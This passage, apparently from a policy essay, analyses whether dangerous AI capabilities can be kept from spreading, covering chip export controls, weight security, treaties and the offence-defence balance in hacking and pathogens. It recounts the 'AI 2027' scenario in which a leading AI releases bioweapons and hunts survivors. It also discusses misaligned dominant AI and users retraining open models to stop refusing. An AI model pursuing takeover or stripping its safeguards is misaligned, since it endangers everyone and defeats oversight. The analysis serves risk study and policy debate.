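| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 4–6 |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 8–10 |

All these figures measure the lag from the release of a closed model. If a company has used a more capable model internally for months, the true lag is that much longer. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

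A lag of a few months is short compared with the decades the proliferation argument covers. Suppose a hundred actors have a dangerous capability for 20 years, each with a 0.1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is 86%. Confining the capability to three actors for the first three months would lower that by only about a third of a percentage point, while confining it for ten years would lower it to 64%. A short delay is therefore valuable mainly if people use it to make the capability less dangerous before it spreads, for example by repairing the software that a new model can attack.

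### What catching up costs

A developer who can't copy a model can still build one, and this gets cheaper as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $167 million in one year, $28 million in two and $4.6 million in three.

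| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| Tenfold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Catching up could be harder or easier than the example suggests. The $4.6 million covers only the computing for one successful run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The developer must also know the better methods, which the leaders may keep secret. Some methods may work well only at large scale, so a small developer would gain less than the average suggests. On the other hand, chips get cheaper. If the price of computing also fell by a third every year, the cost after three years would be about $1.4 million. A developer who starts from an open-weight model may need to spend even less.

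The example also keeps the model's ability fixed. A developer who spends $4.6 million in 2029 gets a model as good as the best of 2026, while the leading developers have better ones by then. But a model that can help someone design a virus is still dangerous after better models exist.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if discovering a better method takes many large experiments but using it afterwards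 takes few. A shortage of chips would then slow developers who discover new methods more than those who copy them.

China's position is consistent with this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. If computing power were the only difference, sixfold yearly gains would take almost 18 months to make up for a 14-fold disadvantage. Chinese models are only a few months behind, so either their developers must also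 be catching up in other ways, or the leaders are using far less than their full capacity for any single model.

Horinger is also large enough for the runs that Kaplan describes. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. At this rate the site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. Non-proliferation can evidently work much better than people expect, but nuclear non-proliferation has had physical advantages that only partly apply to AI.

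| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting production | Reactors and enrichment plants are large and leave traces | Large data centres are visible, but their calculations aren't |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | A finished model copies at almost no cost |
| Physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Many chips for training, far fewer for use |
| Suppliers | Many countries have uranium, but few can enrich it | A few companies make nearly all advanced chips |

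Outsiders are good at finding big data centres. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on Huawei's roofs and estimate how much power the buildings could use. They could also see that fans were turning. But satellite images don't show whether a building is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't know how China uses its computing power unless the companies that supply it check who their customers are.

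The deeper difference is that physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed for a particular AI ability falls every year as algorithms improve. If that number fell sixfold a year for three years, a hundred chips running for four or five months could match the result of a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a hundred chips are too few to see from space.

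Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium as the input governments can use to control the technology. Chips have fewer sources than uranium, which makes AI easier to control in one respect. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A few governments could therefore restrict most of the world's supply if they agreed to.

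### Chip controls

There is strong evidence that this concentration gives governments real power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output that year would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

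*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further and says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased its own a hundredfold. This seems too strong. Huawei starts from a 25th of Nvidia's output, so a hundredfold increase would give it four times what Nvidia makes now, and the claim would hold only if Nvidia grew more than eightfold in the same period. Its warning about exports is more useful. The paper estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

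The United States began restricting exports of such chips in 2022, but it has changed course several times. In January 2026 it eased the rules for the H200, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those products were chips at about $30,000 each, Nvidia sold around 80,000 of them, roughly another Horinger in three months. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but did not say why or for how long. Parekh adds that Beijing had been blocking imports to help Chinese chipmakers, so China's shortage is partly its own choice.

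Chinese companies have also legally rented chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates this rented capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, or 12 Horingers, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to Parekh, Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and this overseas access was vital to training Kimi K3.

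The forecast predates a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule will stop companies from using chips remotely to get around the limits on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing this service have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Moonshot has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and it is unclear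 how many licences it will grant.

If chips matter as much as the rule's supporters think, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If they don't, that would suggest that imitators need fewer chips than expected.

A fixed limit will also weaken with time. The rule treats computing power above about 760 H100s as significant. Today, a company renting just under that amount would need around ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, it could get the same result in less than four months. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule.

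These controls also do little to stop someone who downloads a trained model. A server with eight H200s has about enough memory to hold a trillion parameters, so one or two such servers can run a model that took thousands of chips to train. Chip controls can slow the companies that publish the most capable weights, but they cannot stop a terrorist group from using weights that are already public.

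### Protecting weights and restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes combining chip controls with two other measures. Governments would track every high-end chip using shipment records, inventories and chips that report their location. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as makers of synthetic DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

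The plan aims to keep AI weapons from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The great powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. The plan isn't meant to leave one country in sole possession, so even if it succeeded completely, several governments would still own highly dangerous systems.

The plan is weakest when developers publish a model's weights, because better security can't protect a file that its owner gives away, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. For models that companies keep private, securing the weights seems very valuable. It doesn't require cooperation from foreign governments, and without it a rival could steal the result of a billion-dollar project for a small fraction of what it cost to develop.

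The American rule of November 2026 also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including an export classification for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the older rule, so the cancellation had little immediate effect. According to Kaplan, the classification would have left out most of the Claude models released in 2026, which is a good argument for defining such controls by what a model can do.

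The government has also restricted access to particular models. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive on foreign access made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic later brought Mythos back for limited use with added safeguards. The directive evidently didn't keep Anthropic's later models off the market, since Raschka lists Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 as publicly available.

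The episode shows that a government can act within days against a company on its own territory, but the resulting delay was only about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could download from 4 November, performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that the UK institute uses to test hacking. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) had already interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could any longer limit powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users. The later test results support that interpretation, at least for hacking at Mythos 5's level. They don't show that more dangerous abilities will be equally hard to contain, since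 neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

### Slowing the leaders

Several proposals would slow the most advanced developers rather than stop others from copying them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, while others want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

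These are still proposals. When Scribner surveyed them in September, Congress was considering several bills, but the United States had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. It had a voluntary scheme that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their own work for safety reasons and resumed it after adding safeguards.

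If only the leading developers slow down, the others will catch up. If the leaders are three months ahead and stop completely while everyone else continues at the usual speed, their lead is gone in three months. If they work at half speed instead, it lasts six. After that, the most advanced developer would be one that had not agreed to slow down, and might be one that publishes its weights. Amodei's proposed wait is nearly as long as the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed on 3 December.

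But if the leaders slowed down, followers who learn from them would slow down too. If half of the followers' progress comes from distillation and published ideas, they would move at half speed after the leaders stopped completely, and would take six months to close a three-month gap. Going beyond the leaders might also be harder than catching up, because the followers would have to make the discoveries themselves with far fewer chips. So even if the leaders lost their lead, the next dangerous capability could still arrive later than if they had kept going.

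Measures against proliferation can therefore make it easier for the leading companies to slow down. If DeepSeek's researchers were right that ending distillation could extend the American lead to nine months, the leaders could stop for three times as long before losing it. The extra time helps only if they use it to work on safety. If a company uses it to pull further ahead instead, its rivals have more reason to steal the technology they can't copy.

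### An international agreement

A slowdown that included the followers would not shorten anyone's lead. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to take part, along with the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. The best reason to think an agreement is feasible is that these countries are few compared with the nearly 200 that might one day use the technology. MIRI wants a worldwide agreement banning the development of superintelligence, but none exists.

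A workable agreement would probably require countries to declare their large data centres, account for their chips and let inspectors check what the chips are used for. Each government would want proof that the others weren't cheating, without revealing its own commercial and military secrets. The threat of sabotage could discourage cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it relatively easy to disrupt a rival's project, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. But a government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project and attack it, and the threat wouldn't deter anyone whose project was too small to find.

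An agreement would have to cover the release of weights as well as training, because a country could otherwise respect every training limit and still publish a dangerous model it already had. Even a strict ban on publication couldn't recall models that were already public, so it would have to take effect before models were dangerous enough to convince every sceptic.

Efficiency gains would make such an agreement harder to enforce each year. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall below 5 × 10²³ within three years to hold capability constant. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few dozen giant sites and eventually have to look for a hundred chips in an office building. An agreement could slow these gains by restricting research into more efficient training, which Yudkowsky thinks is necessary, but governments would then have to police what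 scientists study and share as well as what companies build. Without such restrictions, chip limits might work for several years, but probably not for the decades a lasting ban would require.

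## Whether defence can hold, and the risks of keeping AI in few hands

If controls on chips and model weights can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, the argument from proliferation depends on its last premise, that nobody will stop the resulting attack or accident. Anyone who rejects that premise has to show that defenders would stop, or at least survive, every attack or accident, not just most of them.

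### What the offence-defence balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of preventing or surviving it. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it, for wars over territory, as the cost of the forces the attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender.

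Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. (They divide the defender's spending by the attacker's, so in their paper a higher ratio favours the attacker.) A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop them. Attacks can also succeed partly or by luck. An exact statement of the balance must therefore specify the defender's spending and the degree of success the attacker expects. For example, how much must an attacker spend to expect to black out a tenth of a country that spends $1 billion on protecting its grid? The answer applies only to that kind of attack between those opponents, so the general claim that AI favours offence means little.

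The ratio also doesn't decide who wins, because the two sides rarely have equal budgets. Suppose a cult can make a pathogen for $1 million, and protecting everyone from it would cost $100 billion. The balance is 1:100,000 in the cult's favour, but governments could afford $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The outcome would depend on whether they spent the money in time, whether the protection reached everyone and whether the survivors could recover. It would also depend on whether governments had to pay again for each new attacker. Air filters work against many pathogens, but a vaccine may work against only one.

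### Software that people can patch

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a contest between attackers and defenders to find software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides search at random. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders miss. If attackers find *A* flaws and defenders find *D*, attackers can expect *A* × (1 − *D*/100) usable flaws. That is nine when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, nine again when each finds 90, and zero when each finds all 100. AI that improves both sides' searches equally would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

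The model assumes that developers introduce no new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Experience in 2026 contradicts the second assumption. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

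The gap has since widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings by 9 November, of which Anthropic had recorded 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells security data, and its count probably misses some fixes, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Many findings may also be harmless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and VulnCheck knows of only two Glasswing flaws that attackers have exploited. But even ten times as many fixes would cover under 6% of the findings.

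Suppose that, in the model, each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but defenders fix only a tenth of those they find. Attackers then have about 82 usable flaws, instead of the nine they would have if defenders fixed every flaw they found. Better searching helps defenders only if repairs keep up. They can keep up where a company controls its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. The main shortage is of people to check and repair software that nobody is paid to maintain, which governments could ease with funding. Users must also install the patches, and hospitals and small public agencies often do so late.

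The head start may already be over, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, hacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in some tests. AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks in those tests lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company, so the results reflect the danger to badly defended organisations better than the danger to well-protected ones.

### Pathogens that people cannot patch

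Cunningham (2025) proposes some deliberately loose models of how AI changes contests between attackers and defenders. If defenders can plug holes permanently, better searching by both sides favours them, because the holes eventually run out. If defenders can only watch the holes, better searching favours attackers, because defenders can't watch them all. Programmers can plug holes in software, but health officials can't make every human body immune to every possible virus, so they mostly have to watch for outbreaks and respond.

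| | Software flaw | Engineered airborne pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A computer and a capable model | Also materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill |
| The remedy | A patch, which costs almost nothing to copy | Vaccines, masks and filters, which factories must make |
| Time to respond | Often weeks, plus time to install the patch | Usually months for a new vaccine |
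| Who stays exposed | Organisations that don't update | Anyone the supplies don't reach |
| Recovery | Restoring data and replacing equipment | Keeping food, power and hospitals running with fewer people |

Attackers need materials and skill, which helps the defence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that governments can act on these physical steps now, for example by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they would work less well if automated laboratories began to supply the practical skill too.

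When a pathogen is spreading and infections double every four days, a response that starts 40 days earlier faces about a thousandth as many cases. Recovery also matters, because even a pandemic that killed a third of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, the leading AI releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities in 2030, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives this AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. Yet in the same scenario, people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.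 He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

Buterin roughly guesses that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He gives a range of about 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one. An 18-fold reduction would bring it to one or less, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8.

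Coverage is a bigger problem. If each carrier of a disease would infect 15 people without protection, and the 18-fold protection covers 90% of the occasions on which it would spread, each carrier still infects 2.25 people (15 × 0.9/18 + 15 × 0.1) and the outbreak grows. Stopping it would require almost 99% coverage, compared with 71% for a disease whose carriers each infect three people. A country could therefore have excellent filters in its offices and schools and still suffer an epidemic that spread through homes and buses.

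Buterin expects people to be harmed in such a war, but he argues that defences need only make an attack likely to partly fail, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would then have good reason not to risk it. His argument requires that the dominant AI does not control every country's police and physical defences, cannot hack them all at once, and cannot persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. He is optimistic about preventing hacking because developers with excellent AI could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. He suggests countering persuasion by giving each person their own AI to check what other AIs tell them.

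He concludes that governments should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. That means making potential victims harder to hurt, so that nobody has to watch every potential attacker. He still supports slowing superintelligence, perhaps with a treaty on advanced hardware, because a delay would give people more time to build defences.

This is a good objection to a story in which only one side benefits from new technology, but it is less reassuring about proliferation. A dominant AI has a lot to lose from a failed attack, which could deter it. Deterrence wouldn't work on a cult that wants to die with its victims, so defences would have to stop the cult's attack. Defenders also might not install the better technology they could have by 2030. Project Glasswing's participants had the better tool for months, and most of the repairs on Anthropic's list still didn't happen.

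### Limits on the defenders

Steven Byrnes's point that a defensive AI would have to obey the law while an attacker ignored it also applies to Buterin's proposal. A defender's AI answers to an owner whom courts can punish. If it discovers that an AI on a company's servers abroad is planning an attack, it can't legally break in and delete it. The defender may need the company's consent, or evidence of a crime and help from police with authority in that country. An AI that gained decisive power by legal means, such as buying companies and winning contracts, might never give anyone grounds to stop it.

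Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but a system built to prevent a takeover would then have some of the powers needed to carry one out. The law also helps defenders, who can raise taxes, recruit experts openly, work with other governments and ask the public for help, while an attacker must hide. These advantages could help a state a great deal if it acts early, but they would help much less in an attack that lasted only a few hours.

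Defenders also have to protect every field at once, because an attacker can choose the weakest. Safeguards on the power grid do nothing against a biological virus. If a successful attack in one field is enough for a catastrophe, spending more on a field that is already safe achieves little.

### Using the time that restrictions buy

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could soon help people carry out attacks that kill millions. But she argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that long-term non-proliferation would be ineffective and invasive, because a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper and inspectors would have to watch more and more people. She recommends using the months between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help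 power companies improve their security. She supports short delays to release because they lengthen this buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

Toner doesn't promise that her plan will work. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also offers the plan as a response to misuse, not to AI systems that escape control.

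Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They also fear that governments would gain permanent power over what people may publish. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, arguing that encryption would help criminals. After courts and officials lifted the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking. For years there have also been free programs that search for software flaws far faster than people can, and they came to be used mainly for defence.

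These precedents support broad access to hacking tools better than broad access to everything. Encryption mostly protects people, and anyone who finds a flaw in software can help to fix it. A model that designs viruses gives the public nothing comparable, because ordinary people can't make their own vaccines. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that preparing schools, hospitals and power grids requires patient coordination, which the US government is bad at. Their alternative could therefore fail if the government neglects this work, although non-proliferation could also fail if a model leaks.

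### When only a few have the technology

Restricting AI to a few owners creates a risk of dictatorship. Someone with enough obedient AI could rule without soldiers or officials who might refuse orders, and non-proliferation would have removed the rivals who could resist. This could happen even if the first government to control the AI were not unusually cruel. The people who most want power tend to fight hardest for it, so the eventual owner might be much worse than the first. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

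A second problem, the one that worries Buterin most, arises even if the owners mean well. If one AI protects everyone and turns out to be misaligned, nobody can resist it. Suppose any advanced AI has a 10% chance of a hidden and dangerous fault. If humanity depends entirely on one system, there is a 10% chance that it is faulty. With three independent systems, the chance that all are faulty falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 27%. Having three is safer if two sound systems can contain a faulty one, and more dangerous otherwise, so the case for having several depends on the offence-defence balance. The case is also weaker if the developers use similar methods, since their systems would then tend to share faults.

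Keeping AI in few hands also makes other countries dependent on those who control it. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a British commentary from May 2026, asks how the United Kingdom can "minimise its strategic dependence" while remaining able to defend itself. The next month, a US directive on foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A US decision could therefore deprive a hospital in Leeds of a model it might need to find its own security weaknesses.

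Having many owners can also lead to war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is long and destructive. A large advantage for offence makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and smaller. The model covers conventional rivals who survive their wars, so the relatively good outcome it finds when offence is strong shouldn't reassure anyone about weapons that could kill everybody.

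Deterrence among a hundred owners would be harder than between two states. A victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked, and a virus or a swarm of small drones might carry no sign of its origin. Someone could also fake an attack to set two rivals against each other. Defences can be threatening too. A state that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a pathogen with less fear of the consequences, so its neighbours might reasonably see the vaccine as preparation for war.

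### A worked comparison

To see how the two dangers trade off, suppose each owner of a dangerous AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of an existential catastrophe through misuse or accident. Suppose also that the probability of someone seizing permanent power is 20% divided by the number of owners, so it is 10% with two owners and 5% with four. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability. If we treat the two catastrophes as mutually exclusive, we can add their probabilities, so the total with *n* owners, in percentage points, is 0.5*n* + 20/*n*.

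| Owners | Misuse or accident | Permanent seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| 6 | 3% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% |

Cutting the number of owners from 20 to two leaves the total risk at 11% and changes only which catastrophe is more likely. Cutting it from 20 to six reduces the total risk to 6.3%, but cutting it further, from six to one, more than triples the risk. Any two numbers of owners that multiply to 40 (20 divided by 0.5) carry the same total risk, and the safest number is close to the square root of 40.

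The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Misuse risk added by each owner | Risk of seizure with one owner | Safest number of owners | Number as dangerous as one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 6 | 40 |
| 0.1% (better defence) | 20% | 14 | 200 |
| 2% (worse defence) | 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5% (stronger checks on power) | 3 | 10 |

Better defence therefore makes it safer to let more people have the technology, which is Buterin's main point. Laws and institutions that prevent any owner from seizing power make it safer to keep the technology in few hands, so someone who wants strict non-proliferation should care a great deal about who oversees the remaining owners.

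The number of owners may matter less than the model assumes. Six companies in one country are effectively one owner if its government can take them all over. Many people can also use an AI model without owning it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let more vetted security teams use Claude with fewer safeguards. Such access gives more defenders good tools without releasing the weights, but it does little to spread power, because the company can close their accounts.

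The totals also leave out how easily people could correct a mistake. A government that restricts a model too tightly can release it later, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. This is a reason to restrict first when the evidence is unclear, unless the restriction lets an owner become too powerful for anyone to overrule.
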